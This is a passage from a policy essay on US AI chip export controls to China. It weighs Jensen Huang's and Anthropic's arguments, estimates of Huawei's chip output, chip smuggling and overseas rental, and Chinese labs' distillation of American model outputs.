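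However, the concession is small, because the United States would have "more of them than any other country" with either 11 times China's compute or 1.1 times. Anthropic's case is about the difference between those two ratios. If methods are equal and both countries' effective compute grows sixteenfold a year, having 11 times the compute gives a lead of ten months, while having 1.1 times gives a lead of less than two weeks.

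Read literally, the principle applies only to the most advanced chips and lets China buy any number of older ones, so it is compatible with licensed sales of the H200, a chip from Nvidia's Hopper generation. American buyers have since had access to the next two generations, Blackwell and then Vera Rubin. The Trump administration also approved the sales only if supply in the United States was adequate, so that Chinese orders would not leave American buyers short.

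But old chips still provide compute. Huang told Patel that developers had trained today's models largely on Hopper chips, so China's own chips, which he considered roughly as good as Hopper, were "plenty good". If developers did train the leading models of spring 2026 on Hopper chips, then licensing H200 sales gives Chinese labs more of the compute they need to train models of that quality. Huang can't easily argue both that old chips are good enough to make the controls useless and that selling more of them makes no difference.

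Huang could try to reconcile the two by pointing to differences in electricity supply. He says the United States is short of power and benefits most from the newest chips, which do more work per watt, while China has power to spare and can make do with older ones. If China already has enough old chips, a few hundred thousand more would change little. That answer relies on the threshold that Patel rejected. It also conflicts with Huang's second principle, because the United States would not need more of the best chips than everyone else if compute beyond a certain amount made no difference.

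### The best case for Huang's view

Someone could defend selling chips to China by arguing that Chinese labs will stay within about six months of the best American models whatever Washington does, and that a successful chip platform lasts for decades. If both are true, the controls do little for America's lead in models and risk its valuable position in chips and software. This argument doesn't require Huang's weaker claims that China is about to win or that compute is unimportant. America could keep the newest chips for itself, sell older ones and put more effort into adoption. Huang told the CSIS audience that Britain invented electricity but America applied it faster and more broadly, and that whoever applies a technology "first and most" wins an industrial revolution.

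Milton Mueller, director of the Internet Governance Project, supports much of this policy for a different reason. He writes in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* that "there is no finish line" in AI. He expects capabilities to keep rising and companies to gain and lose market share, as happened with earlier computers and networks. If he is right, a six-month lead on any given date has no special value. He also argues that American technology companies came to lead by competing in open markets. He cites cryptography, where American companies became leaders after the government tried and failed to control the technology in the 1990s.

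The comparison with cryptography is weak because anyone can copy encryption software at almost no cost, while only a few factories can make advanced chips. The comparison fits controls on model weights better. Mueller also calls an all-powerful superintelligence a fantasy, but his argument is much less convincing if Amodei is right that AI has begun to speed up its own development. Huang can't fully adopt Mueller's argument, since he told the Senate that America "must win the global AI competition".

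The most important part of Huang's case is the claim that Chinese labs will stay close whatever Washington does, and he has not established it. China may have kept up partly because the controls were late and easy to get around. A six-month lag under weak controls does not show how far behind Chinese labs would be under strict ones.

### What the critics add

Some of Huang's critics mainly question his reliability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, calls him an "unreliable narrator" who is promoting his own company's interests. Earlier on the day of his CSIS appearance, Huang met members of the Senate Banking Committee and pressed them to drop a provision that would have made sales to China harder, according to Combs, in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang courts Washington amid China chip export debate*. Nolan also notes Huang's vested interest, but adds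 that he is not the only one who thinks China may be catching up.

In *Everything Jensen Huang said about China is out the window* (The Straits Times, November 2026), Bloomberg Opinion columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote that self-interest used to explain Huang's advocacy easily, but that the explanation had become "a lot murkier". Her column followed reports that he had an affair with a woman whom US intelligence officials suspect of being a Chinese spy. Huang testified that he had not believed she was a spy and had never given her sensitive information. Thorbecke leaves open whether he was right about China. The scandal is a reason to give his unsupported word less weight, but it doesn't affect how many months Chinese models are behind or how hard it is to leave CUDA.

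Brian Phillips writes in The Ringer's *The Biggest Lie in the Jensen Huang Story* (2026) that Nvidia has been helping China stay in the AI race. If so, Chinese labs needed American chips to stay close, and their progress is poor evidence that they would do as well without those chips.

Huang's own account of smuggling now supports the same conclusion. CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* (2026) reports that he once said he was certain nobody was diverting Nvidia's chips to China. On 3 December he told senators he believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). The more smuggled chips Chinese labs have used, the less their closeness can show that China has enough compute of its own.

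## Whether restrictions speed up China's own chipmaking

Critics of the U.S. chip controls argue that keeping Nvidia's chips out of China builds up Nvidia's future competitors. They reason that Chinese companies that cannot import American chips have to buy from Huawei and other domestic chipmakers. Those sales pay for research and factories, and demanding customers show the chipmakers what to fix. They expect Chinese chips to eventually become good enough and plentiful enough to replace Nvidia's at home, and then to compete with them abroad.

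Export controls could speed up Chinese chipmaking and still achieve their purpose. The speedup would defeat that purpose only if the additional Chinese chips provided as much compute as the imports China lost, early enough to matter.

### Huawei's customers

Huawei does have guaranteed demand for its AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that Huawei has orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent and expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. It also reports that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen to zero. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, has said that its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Huawei* (2026).

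But Huawei could not have filled many more orders. It admitted in September that supply was not keeping up (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). Chinese analysts also thought production capacity, rather than demand, was holding back its newest chip, the Ascend 950DT (中财网, 2026, *华为自研HBM突破位宽翻倍 960DT成国产大模型训练新底座*).

A company that already sells every chip it can make does not sell more when a government bans its competitor. It can raise prices and invest with more confidence, but both take years to increase output. For the same reason, Huawei would probably lose few sales today if China imported a moderate number of Nvidia chips. Anthropic notes that the Chinese cloud executive who called the effect of American chips "huge" also dismissed the worry that importing them would slow China's drive for self-sufficiency. However, that executive's company would presumably have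 been a buyer.

### What Huawei has learned

Customers have helped Huawei most with software. CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA, is years behind, according to Epoch AI, which published a detailed model of Huawei's production in 2026. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Huawei learns what to fix from failures like this. As Chinese labs move more work to Ascend, they will find more faults, and they may tell Huawei early what their next models need. Nvidia improved CUDA through the same kind of exchange with American labs.

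Epoch AI thinks this feedback could improve Huawei's chips faster than their specifications suggest, but has barely begun. Chinese labs still use Nvidia hardware when they can get it. The feedback effect is the best-supported part of the backfire claim, because labs that could buy Nvidia chips freely would have little reason to put up with CANN.

Huawei also makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. Huawei planned to ship a system with 8,192 chips by the end of 2026. In that larger system, distant chips share connections that can become congested, and Huawei has not published the measurements that would show how well the system works.

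The chips themselves have improved less, partly because Huawei had to change factories. TSMC reportedly made many of the logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, for the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025. The Ascend 950 depends much more on SMIC, and Huawei shrank each die from about 665 to 400 square millimetres. Epoch AI thinks Huawei did this because large dies are more likely to contain a defect. The 950 has less processing power than the 910C, as Chris McGuire pointed out in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations.

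### How much Huawei produces

The best-known estimate is that Huawei will make 4% as much aggregate compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. Anthropic quoted these figures from McGuire in *2028*. McGuire took each chip's total processing performance from the two companies' public roadmaps and multiplied it by the number of chips he expected them to make. The 4% and 2% figures assume a deliberately generous scenario, in which Huawei makes twice the output he thought realistic. Anthropic did not mention this, although the realistic scenario would have supported its argument more strongly.

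In *AI and the American Dream*, his June testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, David Feith (2026) said that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. He cited McGuire's analysis for these figures, so they are not independent of it. To compare output, he used an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, which compared Huawei's production with all American production instead of only Nvidia's.

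| Estimate | Huawei's output in 2026 | Share in 2026 | Later share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, generous scenario | 2 million chips | 4% of Nvidia's | 2% in 2027 |
| McGuire, median scenario | 1 million chips | Under 3% of Nvidia's | 1% in 2027 |
| Institute for Progress, cited by Feith | Equal to 62,000–160,000 Nvidia B300s | 1–2% of US production | None given |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million chips | Under 4% of Nvidia's | About 1% in 2028, using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory |

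The newest estimate, from Epoch AI, puts Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's at 23 million. Even at the end of the range most favourable to Huawei, its output would be only 6% of Nvidia's.

Huawei has nevertheless made more chips than most analysts expected. For 2025, McGuire's median scenario was 400,000 chips and his generous figure was 800,000. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made 800,000. But many of those chips contained Taiwanese dies and Korean memory, so they are poor evidence of what Chinese factories can do.

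Comparing processing power also understates how useful Huawei's chips are for some tasks. Nvidia's B300 does nearly seven times as many operations a second as Huawei's 950DT at low precision, but it moves data to and from memory only twice as fast. Memory speed often matters more than processing power when a model produces a reply token by token. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, $40,000 for the B300 and $20,000 for the 950DT, both chips provide the same memory speed per dollar. But if Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output measured by memory speed would still be 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028.

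### Lithography machines and memory

The most advanced lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print circuit patterns on silicon. According to Gregory Allen's 2025 testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, SMIC reportedly ordered one in April 2018, but the first Trump administration blocked the sale. SMIC therefore uses older machines and prints fine patterns in several passes, which is slower and more expensive. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects this twofold gap to last through 2030 and does not expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines before then.

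The lack of EUV limits the quality of Huawei's chips more than their number. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecasts that SMIC's capacity for advanced chips will grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all of that capacity for Ascend, it could make tens of millions of dies a year.

Huawei cannot finish that many chips because it lacks enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory dies and placed beside the logic die. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million HBM stacks before the United States restricted sales in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that supply to run out in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that, of Huawei's 1.5 million chips for the year, only 240,000 use Chinese HBM, while 510,000 use foreign HBM and 750,000 use slower memory. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing,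 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese memory maker was yet producing HBM in volume.

Chinese production should grow quickly. Epoch AI uses a forecast that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, will increase its HBM capacity from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Nvidia would then have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei, down from 73 times, counting only Huawei's Chinese supplies. But Nvidia's chips are improving too, and in 2028 they will do about nine times as much computing per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's, up from 2.7 times in 2026. Nvidia's overall lead in computing power would therefore only halve, from about 200 times Huawei's to 100 times.

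Some analysts are more optimistic about China. *Escape Velocity*, a forecast by the consultancy Futurum, puts China one product generation behind in HBM, with a chance to catch up in 2028. According to Forkast, the equity research firm Bernstein projects that domestic chips will supply 55% of China's AI chip market by 2027, up from 17% in 2023, and that production capacity will exceed demand by 2028. But the domestic share can rise just because imports fall, even if Chinese output doesn't grow, so China could supply most of its own market and still have far less compute than the United States.

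Huawei's next chip is further evidence of both rapid progress and dependence on imports. Huawei moved up the release of the Ascend 960's training version by three quarters, to early 2027. It should have about the same processing power as the H100 and more than twice the memory speed. McGuire had not expected a Huawei chip better than the H200 until the end of 2027. But *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) reports that Huawei has told some customers the new chip will largely use memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix, because Chinese suppliers cannot make enough. Each chip needs 288 gigabytes of memory, three times as much as the version of the 950DT in Epoch AI's estimate, so the Chinese HBM that goes into 240,000 of those chips would be enough for only 80,000 of the new ones.

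Huawei hopes to get around its lack of EUV after 2030 with LogicFolding, which stacks layers of logic vertically. It has already used this in a phone chip, where it reports 54% more transistors in the same area. AI chips are much larger and hotter, which makes stacking harder, and Huawei does not plan a stacked Ascend until 2030, two years after Nvidia is likely to stack denser logic in 2028. Still, LogicFolding is an example of restrictions leading to new methods, and China can import most of the machines it needs for the first, two-layer stage.

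### Selling Chinese chips abroad

Huawei wants to compete with Nvidia worldwide and has explored markets such as Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). But HardverFokusz.hu reported that by October Huawei was keeping its chips mainly for China and planned hardly any exports. While supply is short, exporting Ascend chips leaves fewer for Chinese labs.

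Chinese cloud companies could also compete by building data centres abroad. In December 2025 McGuire found no evidence that any Chinese company owned and operated a large AI data centre outside China. He argued that selling China large numbers of H200s would make such projects possible for the first time. Nvidia imports could also free Ascend chips for export. Selling to China might therefore help Nvidia keep customers there while creating more competition elsewhere, which complicates Huang's argument that American sales protect the American platform.

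### What China would have done without the controls

Huawei's sales grew after the controls, but that does not show how much of the growth the controls caused. Anthropic notes that China's national chip fund and its Made in China 2025 plan preceded the controls by years. Allen adds that the Communist Party had already ordered government agencies and many state companies to replace foreign technology within three years.

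Beijing itself has also kept Nvidia out, turning away first the H20 and then the H200. McGuire thought refusing the H20 was almost certainly a tactic to get better chips, but Beijing was still holding back the better H200s almost a year after Washington offered them. Feith suggests that some officials want to make Chinese labs rely on Huawei, while others may be waiting for Nvidia's Blackwell chips or getting better chips through other routes. If Beijing is protecting Huawei's market, it can guarantee demand for Huawei's chips without US export controls.

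Mueller acknowledges much of this, noting that China was already promoting domestic chips and citing the $47 billion third round of its chip fund, which began in May 2024. But he argues that Chinese companies had been willing customers of American suppliers, so cutting them off helped their government get the self-sufficiency it wanted. If he is right, the controls gave those companies a commercial reason to use domestic chips, as Beijing was already asking them to do.

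Allen describes a case that supports part of Mueller's argument. In April 2018 the United States imposed export restrictions on the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE, which alarmed Chinese leaders and executives. The following year the memory maker YMTC began replacing American equipment, a project that employed more than 800 people full-time at YMTC and its suppliers. No significant US export controls applied to YMTC at the time, but it was preparing for controls that might come later.

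Allen concludes that the controls increased China's desire for its own chip industry, but he warns that this does not mean China will build one faster. China made some of its greatest progress in solar cells and electric cars, which the United States did not restrict. Foreign companies sometimes helped, as when Tesla worked with Chinese suppliers that now also serve its competitors. Chip equipment companies likewise used to train Chinese customers to use their machines, but the October 2022 rules ended this for advanced chips.

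Feith gives a similar list of industries and concludes more firmly that loosening the controls would "subsidize" Chinese chipmaking. The examples show that China can build a successful industry without controls, but they don't rule out that controls sometimes contribute. Allen himself cautions against relying on such anecdotes.

Huawei's history is better evidence that the controls did not create Nvidia's rival. In August 2018, Huawei launched an advanced phone chip weeks after Apple. A year later, it had an AI chip that TSMC made with a process Nvidia did not use for its AI chips until 2020. The first Trump administration then cut Huawei off from TSMC. Without that restriction, Huawei would probably have better chips today, but it would depend on a Taiwanese factory to make them.

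Allen also thinks it possible, "perhaps even likely", that the first cluster of a million AI chips would have been in China if the Biden administration had not blocked exports. At the prices he gives, the chips alone would have cost $25 billion to $60 billion. China had the electricity, but it is less clear who would have paid. In late 2025, American cloud companies were spending about seven times as much as Chinese ones on AI data centres. McGuire attributes the gap mainly to the shortage of chips, while Chan says that Chinese labs are also short of capital. A large internet company or the state would therefore probably have had to pay for the cluster. Allen's prediction is also compatible with Mueller's argument, because the controls could have prevented China from building a huge cluster and still strengthened Huawei.

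Allen says no change in American policy would now persuade China to stop replacing foreign equipment. If he is right, the claim that the controls backfire is a better argument against having started them than against keeping them, because selling chips again would not restore China's trust in American suppliers.

### How the answer changes with the time horizon

To test the backfire claim, the table compares Huawei's output with the chips Nvidia might otherwise have sold to China. Before the controls, China provided 20% to 25% of Nvidia's revenue, according to McGuire. The comparison uses two assumptions: that China would have bought a fifth of Nvidia's output or, because American demand has grown so much, only a tenth. The table's figures are in millions of H100 equivalents and are based on Epoch AI's production estimates.

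| Year | Huawei's output | A tenth of Nvidia's output | A fifth of Nvidia's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | About 1 | About 10 | About 20 |
| 2030, optimistic for Huawei, with Nvidia still at its 2028 level | 12–18 | About 10 | About 20 |

The comparison favours the backfire claim by treating all of Huawei's output as a result of the controls. Even so, the lost imports are about 2.6 to 5 times Huawei's output in 2026 and 10 to 20 times in 2028. Counting other Chinese chipmakers would narrow the gap only slightly, since Epoch AI attributes about 80% of China's domestic AI compute to Huawei. Someone who expects the decisive period by 2028, as Anthropic does, can therefore support the controls while accepting that they help Huawei.

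The answer is less certain by 2030. In the optimistic case, Huawei alone makes more than China would have bought at a tenth of Nvidia's 2028 output, but Nvidia's output will probably keep growing between 2028 and 2030. Without controls, China would also still have many chips from earlier years. The controls could leave China with less compute throughout the 2020s but a larger, more independent chip industry in the 2030s. Ding's doubts about short timelines therefore weaken the case for controls.

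In the long run, controls on chipmaking machines matter more than controls on chips. Feith says that finished chips give China compute now, while the machines let it make its own advanced chips later. A government that expected powerful AI in the late 2030s might therefore allow chip sales to China but block sales of the machines, so that Chinese chipmakers would face foreign competition without the best equipment. But this would work only if Beijing let its companies buy the chips.

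Restrictions on machines can backfire too. YMTC's search for replacements brought new business to Chinese equipment makers, and SMIC has good reason to work with any domestic company that can supply the machines the Netherlands won't. Whether the controls strengthen China in the long run probably depends on its progress in lithography. If Chinese companies build good EUV machines in the early 2030s, and would have taken much longer without the restrictions, the backfire claim will be right for anyone whose timeline extends that far. If they are still struggling in the late 2030s, the controls will have held China back for most of two decades.

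## Smuggled chips, rented chips and copied model outputs

Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers produce too little compute to explain how Chinese developers stay within months of American ones. But Chinese developers have also used American chips and models. Smugglers have brought restricted Nvidia chips into China, Chinese companies have rented such chips in other countries, and Chinese labs have trained models on the outputs of American models. These practices weaken the argument, which an opponent of chip controls might make, that compute matters less than Anthropic believes.

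Someone who overlooks some of a lab's compute can conclude that its methods are better than its rival's when they are worse. By the earlier calculation, a Chinese lab that is six months behind with a tenth of its American rival's chips must have methods 2.5 times as efficient as its rival's. But if it also rents enough chips abroad to bring its compute up to half of its rival's, the same lag means its methods are only half as efficient.

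Copied outputs also make a lab's methods look more efficient than they are, because a rival has already paid for part of the result.

### Estimates of diversion

The largest criminal case concerns servers from Super Micro Computer, a California company. In March 2026 prosecutors charged its co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, and two others with conspiring to divert billions of dollars' worth of servers to China (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*). One of them, a contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). On 8 December prosecutors also charged Shuwei Shao, the head of a Chinese electronics company (The Straits Times, *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia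 technology*, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the other two defendants are fugitives.

Prosecutors valued the servers at more than $2.5 billion, which includes parts other than Nvidia's chips. The figure has not been tested at trial, although Sun's plea makes it hard to doubt that some scheme existed.

The case also involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that US authorities have investigated since 2024. Prosecutors say Shao financed servers for Megaspeed and its customers and coordinated shipping the servers to China. They have not charged Megaspeed, which says its business is lawful. *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department added the company and six affiliates to the Entity List in November over suspected diversion.

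The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) describes internal records, obtained by Reuters, of about $13.3 billion in Megaspeed deals from 2024 and 2025. The total covers 110 entries, including deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping transactions, so it doesn't measure Megaspeed's revenue or the value of its chips. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary ordered 2,248 H200 servers for $547 million, and a $445 million agreement with an Alibaba-owned company in Singapore also covered 2,248 "computing modules". The matching numbers suggest the records count the same machines twice, once when Megaspeed bought them and once when it rented them out. Reuters could not establish which deals went through, who used all the equipment or whether the sellers had any export licences they needed. The records are better evidence of large-scale renting than of smuggling.

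SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the chip supply chain, estimates that enough restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China to draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity. Nanos and colleagues explain that the firm has consistently found that suppliers ship far more chips than it can find in data centres outside China.

Nanos and colleagues' public evidence comes from trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending there. That gap alone does not show smuggling, because Taiwan records where it ships goods and China records where they were made. A Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia therefore counts as an import from Taiwan in China's figures, but not as an export to China in Taiwan's. The statistics also include ordinary servers, which the controls do not cover, so Nanos and colleagues used prices to distinguish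 them from controlled ones. Servers from Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary machines. They put the value of the suspicious trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026.

The table converts these figures into numbers of chips, based on eight chips per server. The assumed price per server is $245,000 in the first two rows, based on Megaspeed's H100 orders, and $400,000 for the trade statistics. For SemiAnalysis's total, the assumed power use is 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and cooling.

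| Evidence | Amount | Approximate number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged Super Micro scheme | $2.5 billion | 80,000 |
| H100 and H200 orders in Megaspeed's records | $1.6 billion | 52,000 |
| Suspicious servers in the 2026 trade statistics | $11 billion | 220,000 |
| SemiAnalysis's total for China | 1.5 gigawatts | 1 million |

The rows may overlap, so adding them up could double-count some chips. The alleged scheme involves fewer chips than the 100,000 in the training example at the start, which is enough for one ambitious model but too few to change a country's position. A million chips would matter much more. Epoch AI puts Huawei's output for 2026 at the equivalent of 880,000 H100s, so China's stock of restricted Nvidia chips could provide more compute than Huawei's output that year.

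But the trade statistics account for only about a fifth of the million. Nanos and colleagues believe re-exports from the United States are the largest source, but their evidence for this is mostly private. Their estimate is plausible, but outsiders can check only a small part of it.

If the estimate is even roughly right, Amodei was too confident about how much smuggling the controls would prevent. He argued in 2025 that hiding $1 billion of chips was feasible but hiding $10 billion was hard. According to Nanos and colleagues, smugglers have moved more than $10 billion of chips in one year, in shipments that show up in public statistics.

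Smuggled chips have probably also helped train at least one prominent model. Anthropic cites US government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on chips that companies may not sell to China. If so, DeepSeek's success is not evidence that a lab can do without such chips.

### Huang's denials and his answers to Congress

In May 2025 Jensen Huang said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting Nvidia's AI chips. He said Nvidia's largest systems weigh nearly two tons, too much for a person to carry off. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia that same month for its records of sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June. Huang later told the Senate that Megaspeed had obstructed Nvidia's inspections, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Grilled By Senators From Both Parties* (Bourg,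 2026).

Huang changed his account in the first week of December 2026. Gioino reports that in a statement prepared for a 1 December interview with two House committees, Huang said that to his knowledge Megaspeed had not sent any chips on to China. By the end of the interview, he had admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, according to Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee. Two days later, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it."

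He blamed leaks further along the supply chain. He explained that Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which build them into systems and sell those to data centres and cloud companies (*An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony*, Decoding Fox News, 2026). He now said only that he did not believe Megaspeed had been diverting chips. Prosecutors connected Megaspeed to the Super Micro case five days later.

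*Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. Nvidia may well have obeyed the law, since its legal responsibility depends largely on what it knew about its customers. But a chip gives a Chinese lab the same compute whether or not Nvidia knew where the chip was going, so Huang's defence of Nvidia doesn't support his claim that China has enough chips of its own.

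### Training in Southeast Asia

Anthropic groups rented chips with smuggled ones as "illicit and evasive compute access", although renting was legal until the November 2026 rule. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their flagship models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia. At the Senate hearing, Tim Scott mentioned reports of Chinese developers remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

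Nvidia often can't tell who is using the chips it sells. When Senator Andy Kim asked about companies that rent out computing power, Huang said the users were "not my customers" and called identifying them a real problem. This also makes it harder to estimate how much compute Chinese labs have, because a count of chips inside China leaves out the ones they rent abroad.

Chinese companies' reactions to the November rule are better evidence of how much they relied on renting. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) reports that the start-up Z.AI was behind schedule on its next flagship model. Moonshot warned that its major releases could come more than a year apart instead of every six months. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027. It was considering moving up to half of its budget for renting and buying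 Nvidia hardware to Chinese suppliers, although those suppliers could not keep up with demand.

Sigrid Wang estimates that overseas data centres supply about 30% of Chinese firms' AI compute. Under the earlier formula, losing all of it would increase the lag by about a month and a half if compute is growing, and by three months if compute is fixed. Moonshot's warning implies a much larger loss. If compute determines how often it can release a model, the doubled interval it warns of means losing about half of its compute. Both estimates could be right, because start-ups own fewer chips than the large internet companies and have to rent more.

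Moonshot may be exaggerating in the hope of a weaker rule, and Z.AI's model could be late for other reasons. But these companies have to answer to customers and investors, who don't like delays. If China had as many chips as Huang told Patel it had, the companies should have been able to replace the rented chips easily.

### What outputs can and cannot transfer

A Chinese lab can use distillation without obtaining American chips. It trains its own model (the student) on replies from a stronger one (the teacher), much as it would on any other text.

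A teacher model's replies can show a student model how to set out a proof, correct a program or use other software to work through a long task. The teacher can also grade the student's attempts. But its replies do not contain its parameters, its training code or its developer's experience of running a hundred thousand chips together, so the student's developer does not learn from them how the teacher was built.

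DeepSeek showed how well this can work in its 2025 paper on R1. It trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples produced largely with R1. One with 32 billion parameters solved 73% of the problems in an American mathematics competition, compared with 47% when DeepSeek trained the same starting model with reinforcement learning instead. DeepSeek cautioned that going beyond the best existing models might still take stronger starting models and more reinforcement learning.

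Copying worked less well in a 2023 experiment at the University of California, Berkeley, where researchers trained small models on ChatGPT's replies. The models copied its confident style well enough to impress human raters but gained little of its factual accuracy. The researchers concluded that developers would do better to improve the underlying model.

The two results are compatible if distillation works best on a model that is already capable, since building one takes compute. Anthropic similarly says that Chinese labs need a minimum amount of compute to distil effectively. Chip controls might therefore reduce the benefit of copying even though they cannot prevent it.

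American developers also withhold some of the output that a student model could learn from. OpenAI, for instance, showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning. A Chinese lab that copies such a model has less to work with than DeepSeek had when it trained its small models on R1's outputs, which included the full reasoning.

### How much copying has there been?

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, about 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI's memo to Congress that month focused on DeepSeek, which had the smallest share in Anthropic's count. By mid-May the White House science office had published its own memo on distillation attacks. China has denied the accusations.

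Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected on its own service, so it may have missed other copying, either there or from other companies' models. But even a large count does not show how many exchanges a lab used in training, or how much its model improved as a result.

Anthropic's *2028* quotes better evidence from inside China. A former ByteDance researcher said that Chinese labs use distillation as a shortcut to avoid investing in their own data pipelines, and an article in a state-owned outlet called it a "back door" that they depend on. These statements suggest the practice is common, but they do not measure its effect either.

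Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who works on open-weight models, doubted in his newsletter Interconnects that distillation explains as much of Chinese progress as Anthropic's accusation suggests. He thought the number of exchanges attributed to DeepSeek was too small to make much difference to a leading model.

The quantities support Lambert's objection in DeepSeek's case. At 5,000 tokens each, all 16 million exchanges would total 80 billion tokens, or 0.4% of the 20 trillion in the earlier training example. That percentage alone would understate Anthropic's case, because a small amount of well-chosen text can have a large effect late in training. But DeepSeek trained its small models on 800,000 examples, more than five times the number of exchanges Anthropic attributed to it. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are over 16 times that 800,000, so the objection is much weaker in MiniMax's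 case.

Chinese labs can also benefit from American models without distilling them. Anthropic says they use the models as research tools, for example. An engineer who gets Claude to improve a training program has gained something from Anthropic's compute and know-how, even if no Claude output goes into the training data. This help is even harder to measure, and it should become more valuable as AI does more of the research.

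### A transfer of know-how or a saving of compute

Distillation provides both, and the proportions depend on the task. Producing the copied replies takes very little compute. A model with a trillion active parameters would need about 1.6 × 10²³ operations to generate 80 billion tokens, roughly a thousandth of the compute for the training run in the earlier example.

The larger saving comes from skipping failed attempts. Suppose a Chinese lab's model solves a type of programming task once in 50 tries. The lab has to generate and check about 50 attempts to get one good solution to train on. An American model that nearly always succeeds can supply one on the first try. Programs and mathematical answers are fairly easy to check, so a lab with enough chips could have found the good solutions itself, and distillation mainly saves compute on these tasks.

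More chips help less when quality depends on judgement, such as how to explain a difficult idea or when to ask a user for more information. An American developer may have spent years choosing examples and grading replies to get this right. A Chinese lab that copies the model's outputs gains some of that know-how, but it can reproduce the developer's choices without learning the reasons for them, which makes the next improvement harder to find.

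In the formula E = C × A, distillation raises the follower's efficiency (A) for abilities the leader has already shown, and leaves its compute (C) unchanged. It can bring a follower close to the leader, but it doesn't help much with overtaking. When the leader releases a better model, the follower has to distill that model too or develop the improvements itself.

### What this does to each side's case

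Chinese labs have used restricted American chips as well as inferior ones, at home and abroad, and have learned from American models. This gives Anthropic an answer to the strong objection that compute can hardly be the main source of the American lead if Chinese labs built nearly equal models with a small number of inferior chips. It doesn't prove that compute explains the lead, because nobody outside the labs knows how many chips each one had.

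The same evidence undermines Anthropic's praise for the controls. *2028* calls them "incredibly successful" but also calls their evasion an "open secret". Both descriptions can be true only if success means that China got fewer chips than it wanted. By that definition, the controls probably did succeed. If China had been free to buy even a tenth of Nvidia's output, it would have received the equivalent of about 2.3 million H100s in 2026 alone, more than twice SemiAnalysis's estimate of restricted chips for all years combined. But the controls did not stop leading Chinese labs from training on the kinds of chips that were meant to be out of their reach.

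Altman's remark that people would "find other workarounds" therefore looks more accurate than it did in August 2025. But Washington had left renting open as a workaround, so its use shows that the controls were incomplete, not that no controls could work.

Smuggling is a greater problem for Huang because it weakens his claim that Chinese labs can stay close without American chips. It is also some of the best evidence for his claim that the controls failed, but he denied the smuggling for more than a year before accepting that it happened.

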